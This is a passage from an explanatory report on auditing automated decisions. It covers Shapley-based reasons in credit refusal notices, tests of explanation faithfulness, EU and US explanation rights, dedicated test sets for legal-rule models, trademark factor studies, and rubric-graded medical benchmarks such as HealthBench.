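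At least two lawsuits challenge the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued in October 2026 to restore the three protections. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second case. A win for the plaintiffs would not change the duty to state reasons.

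The end of the effects test arguably makes accurate notices more important, because a false reason can hide intentional discrimination, which the law still forbids. But even an accurate notice can leave a problem hidden. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A lender that truthfully states "length of employment" has met its duty to give a reason, but the applicant still cannot tell whether that factor was a proxy for something else. In the same month, the advocacy group Better Markets criticised another federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, saying its AI framework overlooks the fair-lending risks that arise when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance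 for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

### From a score to a list of reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo give a detailed procedure for finding the principal reasons behind a model's refusal. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The paper assumes that the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default, as predicted by the model, is above a threshold. The lender groups the model's inputs into factors and chooses a reference applicant who would be approved. It then divides the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference applicant's score among the factors, and lists those with the largest shares.

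**Grouping.** Each group should correspond to a reason that the applicant can understand. Suppose a model has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, which contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to an applicant's score. Recent credit inquiries (requests by other lenders to see the applicant's file) contribute 0.9. If the lender ranks each input separately, inquiries come first. If it groups the three inputs as "late payments" and their effects simply add up, late payments come first with 1.5. The grouping is a matter of judgement, and it can affect which reasons the lender gives the applicant.

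A factor's contribution to an applicant's score is always measured relative to a reference applicant. Suppose each extra year of credit history lowers the risk score by 0.1, and each extra ten percentage points of utilisation (the share of available credit in use) raises it by 0.4. An applicant has three years of history and 60% utilisation. Compared with a barely approved applicant who has four years and 30%, history adds 0.1 to the risk score and utilisation adds 1.2. Compared with a very strong applicant who has 20 years and 20%, history adds 1.7 and utilisation adds 1.6. The main reason for refusal changes from utilisation to length of credit history, although the model and the application are the same.

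Nair and colleagues say it is common to use very favourable values, often close to the maximum, but they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. They also discuss the approved profile nearest to the refused applicant, which would show the smallest changes needed for approval. This profile is harder to explain to customers because it differs from one applicant to the next, and its position depends on a boundary that the lender has only estimated from data.

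Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because a notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The CFPB's commentary partly supports this view. It accepts a method that compares the applicant, factor by factor, with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the threshold. But it also accepts a comparison with the average for all applicants, and any method that produces results substantially similar to either. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same person on the same scorecard, state different main reasons and both comply.

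The procedure computes each factor's contribution to the log-odds of default, a scale on which 0 means a probability of 50% and higher values mean more risk. If each factor affects the log-odds independently, its contribution is the difference in log-odds it creates between the two applicants. In a linear model, this is the factor's weight multiplied by the difference in its value.

Many models also contain interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Shapley contributions divide these joint effects. The method comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to share the winnings of a game among cooperating players. The lender starts with the reference applicant and switches the factors, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values, recording how much each switch raises the score. The amount may depend on the order of the switches, so the lender averages over every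 possible order. With two factors, A and B, there are only two orders:

contribution of A = ½ × (rise when A switches before B + rise when A switches after B)

The contributions always add up to the full difference between the two applicants' scores. Nair and colleagues use a version called Baseline Shapley, which only requires the lender to run the model on mixtures of the two applications. Two factors need four runs, and each further factor doubles the number. Ten groups of inputs would need 1,024 runs, which is easy, but 100 separate inputs would need about 10³⁰ without a shortcut. Models with only simple interactions allow one.

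The lender ranks the factors by contribution and states the top few, usually up to four. The notice contains no numbers, so the applicant cannot tell whether the fourth reason mattered nearly as much as the first or hardly at all.

### Factors that matter only together

In November 2026 Shanklin and colleagues published an example in which this ranking omits the factors whose correction would help most. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments independently add 3, and recent inquiries independently add 2.5.

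In half of the possible orders, credit history switches before utilisation and adds nothing. In the other half, it switches after utilisation and adds the full 4. Its average contribution is therefore 2, and so is utilisation's.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
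| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries but leaves out utilisation. If the credit bureau got the utilisation figure wrong, the applicant has no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower her score more than correcting either factor on the notice.

The omission can determine whether she gets the loan. Suppose the reference applicant has log-odds of default of −5, a probability of 0.7%, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. With all four factors against her, the applicant has log-odds of 4.5, a probability of 98.9%. If she corrects both factors on the notice, her probability falls to 27% and the lender refuses her again. If she corrects late payments and utilisation instead, it falls to 8% and the lender approves her.

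The example depends on the notice listing only two reasons, since a notice with four would have listed all four factors. But a model with 20 or 30 factors raises the same problem even when the notice lists four reasons, and the more interactions the model contains, the more joint effects the method has to split.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if *either* credit history or utilisation is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each appears to have no effect, and the notice would omit both. Shapley contributions are again 2 and 2. The applicant would want to know whether she has to correct one factor or both, but the contributions are the same in either case.

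Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking still has to justify it as a way of choosing what to disclose, but they do not propose a replacement rule. An auditor could at least compute both columns of the table for a sample of refusals and examine those where the rankings disagree.

The notice could also state the combination of factors. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that researches financial technology, discusses a hypothetical model in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). In that model, late mortgage payments indicate much more risk on a balance of $200,000 than on one of $50,000. Naming both factors together would describe the model more accurately, but an applicant might conclude that she should pay down the mortgage first, even if that meant missing payments on other loans. FinRegLab leaves open whether the law requires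 this much detail.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

An auditor can use many published tests to check whether a notice is faithful, but the tests do not always give the same result. Researchers designed two common ones, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for models that classify text, where the test deletes words. In a credit model, the auditor can instead replace factors with the reference applicant's values.

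Sufficiency measures how much of the prediction disappears when only the named factors remain:

sufficiency = original probability − probability with only the named factors

A low value is good, because it means that the named factors nearly account for the prediction by themselves. Comprehensiveness measures how much disappears when the named factors are gone:

comprehensiveness = original probability − probability without the named factors

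Here a high value is good, because it means that the prediction depended on those factors.

The applicant with four bad factors illustrates the conflict. Her original default probability is 98.9%, and the table compares two possible notices.

| Reasons on the notice | Probability with only these factors against her | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability after correcting them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
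|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 62% | 0.37 | 27% | 0.72 |
| Late payments, utilisation | 12% | 0.87 | 8% | 0.91 |

The notice with inquiries scores higher on sufficiency, but the one with utilisation scores higher on comprehensiveness. High utilisation has an effect only when combined with a short credit history, so without that history it adds nothing to what late payments explain. But correcting it also removes the effect of the short history. Both results are correct because the tests measure different things about the same model.

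Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three well-known tests. The third, called infidelity, checks whether the numbers assigned to the factors predict how the score changes when the inputs change. They attribute the disagreement to the explanations, which are ambiguous. "Late payments and inquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on these factors or that they would have been enough for a refusal. Other researchers have concluded from similar conflicts that some of the tests are too unreliable to use in practice. Shanklin and colleagues disagree and argue that the purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice.

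One purpose of refusal notices is to help applicants correct errors. This favours comprehensiveness, because that test measures what would happen if the applicant corrected the stated problems. The commentary requires accurate reasons but does not specify a test, so a lender could run several and report whichever its notices pass. To prevent this, an auditor should choose the test, the reference applicant and the number of reasons before seeing any results, and publish all three with the score.

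### A comparison of explanation tools from 2023

The largest public comparison of such tools for lending is a 2023 study by FinRegLab with Blattner and Spiess, who were then at Stanford. They used credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build models ranging from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. They selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies supplied explanations of the refusals, and the researchers added four open-source tools. Each tool listed four "drivers", the model inputs it rated most responsible for a refusal.

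Most of the tools used SHAP or LIME. SHAP computes a type of Shapley contribution that averages over many applicants instead of using a single reference. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one applicant and takes the reasons from that model's weights.

Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the team measured fidelity (its term for faithfulness) indirectly. In the lookalike test, the team found other applicants with nearly the same values for the four drivers and checked whether the model accepted them. If it did, something other than the four drivers must have mattered. In the change test, the team altered the four drivers, in a favourable direction where possible, and counted how many refused applicants the model would then accept. The team measured consistency by counting how many of the four drivers two tools had in common.

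| Model and method | Lookalikes accepted (lower is better) | Refused applicants accepted after the change (higher is better) | Drivers shared by two tools, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | 13% | 1.8 |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Complex models, random drivers | 33% | 2% | – |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | 9% | 2.4 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | 16% | 1.1 |
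| Logistic regression, random drivers | 27% | 2% | – |

The SHAP rows cover only tools that picked the inputs that contributed most towards refusal. Other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their contribution regardless of direction. They did worse on the complex models, which is unsurprising because such a ranking can list a factor that strongly favoured the applicant as a reason for refusing her.

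On the complex models, SHAP clearly did best on both tests, while LIME was barely better than picking inputs at random. Nair and colleagues had pointed out a likely cause a year earlier: a straight-line approximation around the refused applicant may be uninformative about an approved applicant far away. On the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the lookalike test, and LIME did better on the change test, in which the team changed the drivers. The lookalike test resembles sufficiency, since it keeps the named factors and lets everything else vary, and the change test resembles comprehensiveness. Real credit data thus show a rough counterpart to the reversal that Shanklin and colleagues derive mathematically.

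Even the good tools often listed different drivers. Two SHAP tools explaining the same refusal by a complex model shared an average of 1.8 of their four drivers. Some of the differences were trivial, such as one tool listing payments 30 days late and the other payments 60 days late. Sorting the inputs into 14 broader categories raised the average to about 2.3. Sorting them by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but that left only four categories, so tools would often agree by chance.

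Agreement was lower still when the same tool explained different models. The highest overlap between any two models was 30%, for SHAP on the two complex ones. This is not necessarily an error, because two models can be about equally accurate but rely on different patterns. If two lenders refuse the same applicant, they may therefore give different lists of reasons, each faithful to the lender's own model.

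The results also suggest that a short list of reasons is of limited help to an applicant. In the change test, altering the drivers identified by the best tool led a complex model to accept only 15% of refused applicants. The team separately asked companies to find realistic changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, and for complex models a few changes were often not enough. When a model's decision depends on hundreds of inputs, four of them rarely account for most of it.

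The study did not test actual notices. The data provider had masked some of the input names, so nobody could translate the drivers into the reasons an applicant would read. A tool could score well in the study and still lead to a misleading notice if the lender grouped the inputs badly. The models were also less refined than those lenders use, and the companies may well have improved their tools since 2023. SHAP's advantage on complex models is still fairly convincing, because it held on two tests that measure different things. The study is a weaker basis for choosing a tool for a simple model, because there the better method depends on the test.

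### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law starts from the personal data behind a decision instead of a list of principal reasons. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because her credit standing was inadequate according to an automated assessment. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, how it had reached its result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that the firm had not provided it.

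The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the meaning of that phrase on 27 February 2025. *The Hollow Explanation*, a 2026 SmarterArticles blog post, quotes the central passage, which requires the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for her to see what information about her the assessment used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step in the calculation satisfies this duty.

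| | US refusal notice | EU right after the 2025 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Refusals of credit and similar adverse decisions, by people or models | Automated decisions, in credit and elsewhere |
| Who explained or had to explain | The lender | In CK's case, the firm that produced the score |
| Content | Principal reasons, usually up to four | Which personal data the firm used, and how |
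| How a factor counted | Not required | Required in terms the person can understand |

Both the US and European systems require the lender to give the actual reasons for a refusal, so a plausible but invented reason fails under either. They differ most on whether the lender must explain how factors interact. A US lender may list only "late payments" and "inquiries". A European firm that has to explain how it used an applicant's data would probably also need to say, for example, that her short credit history and high utilisation counted against her only in combination. An auditor in Europe should therefore check the description of how the factors combine as well as the list of factors.

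A good description may still not reveal whether the decision was right. SmarterArticles cites 2026 work by three researchers in Germany showing that, for mathematical reasons, a person cannot use the most popular explanation methods to determine whether the decision about her was wrong. This limits what faithfulness can achieve, because a faithful explanation of a bad model describes that model accurately.

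Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. They may ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it may add little in a case like CK's. It could matter more where a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. An auditor should confirm which date now applies to credit scoring before treating the article as binding.

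Colorado is moving closer to the European approach. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's implementing rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Seeing the data could help the applicant with the wrong utilisation figure more than the notice would. She could find the error even though the ranking had left utilisation off the list, if she recognised it among what may be hundreds of entries.

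## Law: testing whether a model uses each condition of a rule

Many legal rules specify how their criteria combine, which a lender's refusal form does not. Negligence requires all four conditions to hold, so the right answer must change if any one of them fails, and an auditor can check whether the model's answer changes too.

Other areas of law use multi-factor tests, in which a court weighs several factors against one another. For example, US courts decide whether a trademark is likely to confuse consumers by considering how similar the marks are, how closely related the goods are, whether the defendant meant to mislead, and several other factors. Courts usually say that no single factor decides the case, so an auditor can't assume that changing one factor should change the outcome.

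Both kinds of rule contain terms that are clear in most cases but unsettled in borderline ones, which lawyers call open texture. Suppose a benefit is available to people who visit a "spouse" in hospital. The word clearly covers a married couple who live together. Whether it covers a couple who married abroad in a ceremony that the authorities never registered is less clear. Until a court or legislature settles the point, an auditor has no agreed answer to mark a model against.

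A rule's purpose can also conflict with its wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which an apartment owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the opposite. People consider both wording and purpose when they judge such cases. Earlier work found that language models' judgements correlated very highly with people's. But a correlation across many cases can be high even if a model handles some kinds of conflict differently from people. Ordinary people's judgements also don't determine what a court would decide.

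### The welfare-benefit experiment

In 1993, Bench-Capon tested whether neural networks could handle problems of open texture, using an invented benefit for elderly people who visit a spouse in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software. Applicants qualify only if they meet all six conditions:

1. They have reached pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
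2. They have paid at least four of their last five contributions.
3. They are married to the patient.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The last condition is hard to learn because neither the distance nor the type of patient predicts anything on its own. The rule defines every term by a number or a yes/no value, so the data include no cases where it is unclear whether someone counts as a spouse. The experiment tests whether a network can recover a precise rule from examples, which is easier than handling open texture.

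Both studies generated artificial applicants. Twelve items of information determined whether an applicant qualified, and 52 irrelevant numbers served as noise. Half of the applicants qualified. The rest fell into six equal groups, each designed to fail a different condition, and all their other details were random. Many of these applicants therefore failed several conditions, with an average of 4.1 in the 1993 data.

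Networks trained on 2,400 such applicants classified about 99% of new ones correctly, in 1993 and again in 2021. Bench-Capon had noticed, however, that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of the cases correctly. An applicant designed to fail on age, with the other details random, has a 6 in 32 chance of having paid enough contributions, about a 30% chance of having little enough capital, and a 50% chance each of being the patient's spouse and of being in the UK. Only about 1.4% of such applicants meet all four conditions. The rest would be refused whatever their age, so they cannot show whether the network uses age.

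Steging and colleagues tested this with dedicated test sets, in which a single condition determines the right answer. For the age condition, they generated 40,000 applicants who met the other five conditions and differed only in age, sex, and details that could not affect the result. They built a second set the same way for the distance condition.

The networks that had scored 99% were correct on about 50% to 53% of the age set and 50% of the distance set. Half of the applicants in the distance set qualified, so approving everyone would have scored the same. On the age set, refusing everyone would have scored 57.5%, which is better than the networks did.

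### Training on cases that fail one condition

Bench-Capon's remedy was to change the training data so that each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. Only that condition can explain the refusal, so the network can learn from the case that the condition matters. The table gives the 2021 results for the simplest network, averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Test with single failures | Age set | Distance set |
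|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 with single failures | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 with single failures | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

More training data helped, but the kind of data mattered more. A network trained on 2,400 cases with single failures did far better on both dedicated sets than one trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. Its accuracy on the ordinary test was about three percentage points lower, but that gap almost disappeared with 50,000 single-failure cases. An auditor who compared only accuracy on the ordinary test would have preferred the network that did worse on the dedicated sets.

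A network that ignored age and distance but applied the other four conditions perfectly would approve every eligible applicant and wrongly approve a third of the ineligible ones, scoring about 83%. The actual network scored only 72.4% (first row), so it must have misapplied some of the other four conditions too. The two dedicated sets cannot identify which ones, and finding out would take a dedicated test set for each.

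Plotting a network's output against age or distance shows what it has learned in place of the rule. The networks trained on single failures in 1993 approved women from about age 45 and men from about 50. They had learned that older people qualify and that women qualify five years earlier, but put both thresholds 15 years too low. In the 2021 experiment with 50,000 such cases, the thresholds were correct.

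Steging and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the benefit, with only the age and distance conditions and no noise. Networks trained on ordinary cases then scored about 98% or more on both dedicated sets, so a small network can learn the two conditions. In the full version, a network could predict most refusals from the other conditions without learning these two.

### Dutch tort law

The invented benefit might be an unusually convenient example, so Steging and colleagues also tested a real rule. Under two articles of the Dutch civil code, a person who commits a wrongful act must repair the resulting damage if five conditions hold. Ten yes/no facts determine whether the conditions hold, so there are 1,024 possible cases, and the person is liable in 112 of them.

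The last column of this table gives the number of cases, out of all 1,024 combinations, in which the condition is the only obstacle to liability.

| Condition | When it holds | Cases that fail on this condition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Someone suffered damage | 112 |
| Causation | The act caused it | 112 |
| Unlawfulness | The act broke an unwritten norm, or infringed a right or a statutory duty without justification | 56 |
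| Protective purpose | Any statutory duty that the person breached was meant to prevent this kind of damage | 42 |
| Imputability | The act is attributable to the person through fault, by law or by common opinion | 16 |

Imputability is rarely the only unmet condition, because any one of three grounds satisfies it. If each ground is independently present half the time, at least one is present on average in seven of every eight cases.

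The networks that the team trained on 5,000 cases, enough to cover practically every combination, scored 100% or very nearly 100% on every test. Covering every combination is seldom possible in practice, and where it is, a lookup table would be enough. The team therefore also trained networks on 500 cases, half with liability and half without, which covered about 35% of the combinations. These networks still scored 98% to 99% on new cases drawn in the same way.

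The networks scored 91% to 94% on the dedicated set for imputability, but a network that ignored imputability would have scored 87.5%, because the person was liable in 87.5% of the cases in that set. The networks made no mistakes when the act was imputable. When it was not, their average output was 0.875, where 0 would have been correct. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks wrongly imposed liability in 87.5% of these cases and had largely ignored imputability.

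The 87.5% error rate does not quite fit the accuracy figures. If all the mistakes were in the non-imputable cases, an overall accuracy of 91% to 94% would mean the networks got roughly half to three-quarters of those cases wrong. Either figure supports the conclusion that the networks had learned imputability badly, though "largely ignored" may be a little strong.

The table shows how this could happen. Only 16 of the 912 cases without liability fail on imputability alone, so a training set with 250 cases without liability contains on average only about four examples to learn from. A network that ignored imputability but applied the rest of the rule perfectly would still score about 99.1% on the ordinary test. Unlawfulness is the only unmet condition in 56 cases, and the networks learned it much better, with an average output of 0.018 when the act was lawful.

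### A three-step audit and its limits

From these experiments, Steging and colleagues derive a method for auditing any trained model:

1. Measure the model's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is good enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the field to design a dedicated test set for each condition of interest.
3. Run the model on these sets, and compare its outputs with the right answers in detail as well as in total.

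They compare this to unit testing, where a programmer checks each part of a program separately. The auditor needs only the model's outputs, so the method works for any kind of model. It resembles the use of counterfactual images for skin classifiers, except that the auditor chooses what to change. If a model fails, the developer can add training cases that target the neglected condition.

The method's main limit is that the auditor must already know the right rule, because someone has to decide the correct answer to every test case. The researchers could calculate the answers for the benefit and the Dutch code, but anyone who can write down a rule this completely can also program a computer to apply it without error, and doesn't need a neural network. The method is more useful when the rule is clear but the facts are not, for example when a model has to work out from letters and statements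 whether someone has paid their contributions. Open texture also limits the method. An auditor can write test cases for clear spouses and clear strangers, but one for the unregistered marriage would only compare the model's opinion with the auditor's.

The method also can't reveal a condition that the model has added. Suppose a network applied all six benefit conditions but also refused people from certain postcodes. If the test applicants all had the same acceptable postcode, the network would pass every dedicated test. The auditor also has to vary the irrelevant details, as Steging and colleagues did with the 52 noise values, and check that they don't change the network's decisions.

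Test values can also be too far apart. The age set contained only multiples of five, so it had no women between 55 and 60, and a network that began to approve women at 57 would have passed.

Conditions can share facts as well. In Dutch tort law, breaching a statutory duty can make an act unlawful and also raises the question of whether the statute was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. An auditor who changes only whether the duty was breached may change two conditions at once. Steging and colleagues therefore had to restrict the combinations in their dedicated sets, and they leave a general procedure for building such sets to later work.

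### Language models and the conditions of a rule

The networks in these experiments received facts already sorted into yes/no answers and numbers. A language model reads a description of the case, so it has to find the relevant facts before applying a rule. An auditor can still build a dedicated test by writing versions of the description that differ in one condition.

For example, suppose a driver runs a red light and dents a parked car. All four conditions of negligence hold. In a second version, the driver runs the light but misses the car, which a falling branch had dented the night before. The driver is still careless and the car is still damaged, but the driver did not cause the damage. A model that holds the driver liable in both versions has not applied the condition of causation. The auditor would need several such pairs for each condition, because rewriting a story also changes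 its length and wording, and the model may respond to those changes. The auditor should also report the results separately for each condition. If each condition had the same number of test cases, a model that always got causation wrong and the other three right would still score 75% overall.

Most large legal benchmarks group tasks by type rather than by the conditions of a rule. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) lists six types from the benchmark LegalBench, including recalling a rule, applying it to facts and stating the conclusion. Grouping tasks this way is useful because a model can succeed at one type and fail at another.

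*CLaw* (2025) found a gap between recalling and applying Chinese law. It tested ten language models on recalling statutes and then on real cases, where they had to work out from the facts which articles applied. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers. Models that recalled statutes more accurately generally reasoned better, but Doubao-1.5-Pro, which had strong recall, was worse at identifying the right articles than models with weaker recall. The models generally scored high on structure and clarity, so a well-organised answer could still apply the wrong law.

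*LEXam* (2025) collected 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 law exams in 116 courses. Some are multiple-choice, and the open questions come with a reference answer and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as which issues to spot and which rule to apply. Models at the time struggled most with open questions that needed several steps of structured reasoning. An examiner can use the guidance to find the step where an answer went wrong. However, exam questions do not come in pairs that differ in one condition, so a correct answer does not show that the model would have noticed if, say, causation had been missing.

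Invented statutes are also useful because a model may remember how a well-known rule usually turns out. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities and Limitations* (2025) describes a test of GPT-3, an early language model, on questions about US tax law. GPT-3 beat earlier systems but did poorly on simple invented statutes, which it could not have seen in training. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3 and since the two 2025 benchmarks, so none of these scores describes current systems. An auditor could still combine the test designs by inventing a statute with five conditions and writing cases that each fail one.

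### Whether judges use every factor

An auditor who expects a model to use every factor in a legal test should know whether judges do so. The best evidence comes from US trademark law, where federal courts go through a list of factors and usually state which side each one favours. Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, read and coded 331 district court opinions from 2000 to 2004. The lists in these opinions varied by region and had six to ten factors.

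Beebe looked for the simplest rule that would reproduce the outcomes in 192 of the opinions, which came from trials before a judge or requests for a preliminary injunction. Predicting that the plaintiff wins whenever the court finds the marks similar was right in 90% of cases. Adding how closely related the goods were raised this to 96%, and a sequence of five factors reached 97%. The plaintiff won all 65 cases where the court found both similar marks and an intent to confuse. The plaintiff lost all 71 cases where the court did not find that similarity favoured the plaintiff, even though courts say that no single factor is decisive.

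Beebe also measured how far the remaining factors lined up with the result, using what he called a stampede score:

stampede score = share of factors favouring confusion − share not favouring it

If seven of eight factors favour confusion, the score is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. A score of 1 means every factor favours it. In the 78 preliminary-injunction opinions that found confusion likely, the average was 0.71, and in 28 of them every factor pointed the same way. In the 68 that did not find it likely, the average was −0.49, so the factors were more divided. Beebe thinks this happens because judges decide the case on a few factors and then adjust their findings on the others to fit. Appeal courts encourage this, because in most regions a judge who skips a factor risks reversal.

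The opinions do not prove that judges reasoned this way. Beebe cautions that the prediction rules reproduce outcomes and may not match the order in which judges considered the factors. The factors also overlap. A company that sets out to mislead customers will probably choose a similar mark and put it on similar goods, so several factors may favour the plaintiff without any adjustment by the judge. One or two factors could then predict the outcomes well even if the judge carefully weighed all eight. In 18 of the 331 opinions, the side that won the test had won fewer factors, so judges did not always bring the factors into line with the result.

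Beebe argues that judges who take this shortcut and rely on the strongest factors are probably deciding sensibly. He cites psychological research in which simple rules based on one or two good cues matched or beat more elaborate calculations. He objects instead to requiring judges to write as though every factor had mattered.

Later studies mostly agree that a few factors dominate, though not always on which ones. *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont* (Reichert) reports that a 2010 study by Blum and colleagues, covering 15 years of decisions from one New York district, largely confirmed Beebe's results. *Trademark Confusion Revealed* (Lim, 2022) recommends that judges concentrate on how similar the marks are, whether the goods compete, and evidence that customers were actually confused. Beebe had found such evidence influential, but plaintiffs often won without it.

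Reichert used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to extend the analysis to about 4,000 decisions of the US trademark office's appeal board from 2000 to 2025. For each comparison of marks, the model scored each of the board's 13 factors from −5 to +5 and quoted the passage that supported the score. Two factors, similarity of the marks and relatedness of the goods, predicted 99.37% of the outcomes, and all 13 predicted 99.79%. Reichert concludes that the test has collapsed to those two factors and that the gain from the other 11 has no practical significance.

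The figures don't fully support that conclusion. In 4,000 cases, the two-factor model would make about 25 mistakes and the full model about eight, so adding the other factors corrects about two-thirds of the mistakes. The corrected cases may be the close ones in which lawyers would expect minor factors to matter. The language model also read each opinion in full, including the result, which may have influenced its scores. Even perfect scores would only reflect what the board wrote about each factor, and the board may have written it to fit the result.

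In the welfare-benefit experiment, four of the six conditions predicted 98.95% of the decisions, although the rule needed all six. Similarly, Reichert's figures showing high accuracy from two trademark factors don't show that the others never matter. Dedicated test sets settled whether the networks used each condition. Researchers could test judges in a similar way by giving them the same invented case file with one factor changed and comparing their decisions.

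The trademark studies matter most to an auditor when the model has learned from past decisions. A model trained on such opinions could match nearly all of them using only two factors, and would then fail an audit based on the full list. Whether this is a fault depends on the rule. The Dutch code requires imputability, so a model that imposes liability without it is wrong, even if judges often made the same mistake. The trademark tests let the court decide how much weight to give each factor, so an auditor can fairly object only if the model ignores a minor factor when the main ones are evenly balanced.

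## Language models: grading written reasoning against professional criteria

A language model can write out reasons along with its answer, and an auditor can grade that text as an examiner grades an essay. Experts first write a rubric, a list of items that a good answer should contain or avoid, and assign points to each item. A person or another model then decides whether the answer meets each item. The score is the total points for the items met, divided by the highest possible total.

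Suppose someone with chest pain asks a chatbot for advice, and the rubric has three items. A reply earns 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about other symptoms, but it loses 4 for suggesting that the user drive to hospital alone. The best possible reply earns 8 points. A reply that recommends an ambulance but adds that driving would also be fine meets the first and third items:

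score = (5 − 4) / 8 = 1/8, or 12.5%

If the reply also asked about other symptoms, its score would rise to 50%, even though it would still contain the dangerous suggestion. Points for good items can offset penalties for bad ones, so an auditor should report the penalties separately from the total.

### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical test of this kind, in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the company built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. TechRound reports a total of 48,562 rubric items, each worth up to 10 points or a penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the responses.

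OpenAI checked this grader against physicians on 34 items that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the physicians' 60,896 judgements and reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. Both rates were between 55% and 75%.

As a grader, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, where a perfect grader would score 1. Macro F1 gives equal weight to items that an answer meets and items that it does not. Physicians marked 77% of the items as met, so a grader that always chose "met" would match them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 did much better than that, but it was far from perfect.

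Physicians disagreed about 22.5% of the cases, where a case is one item applied to one answer. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause. Missing information in the conversation or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

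Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. In a chart by OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and o3, a later model, scored 59.8%. In April 2026 the company released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' real conversations with chatbots. At least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

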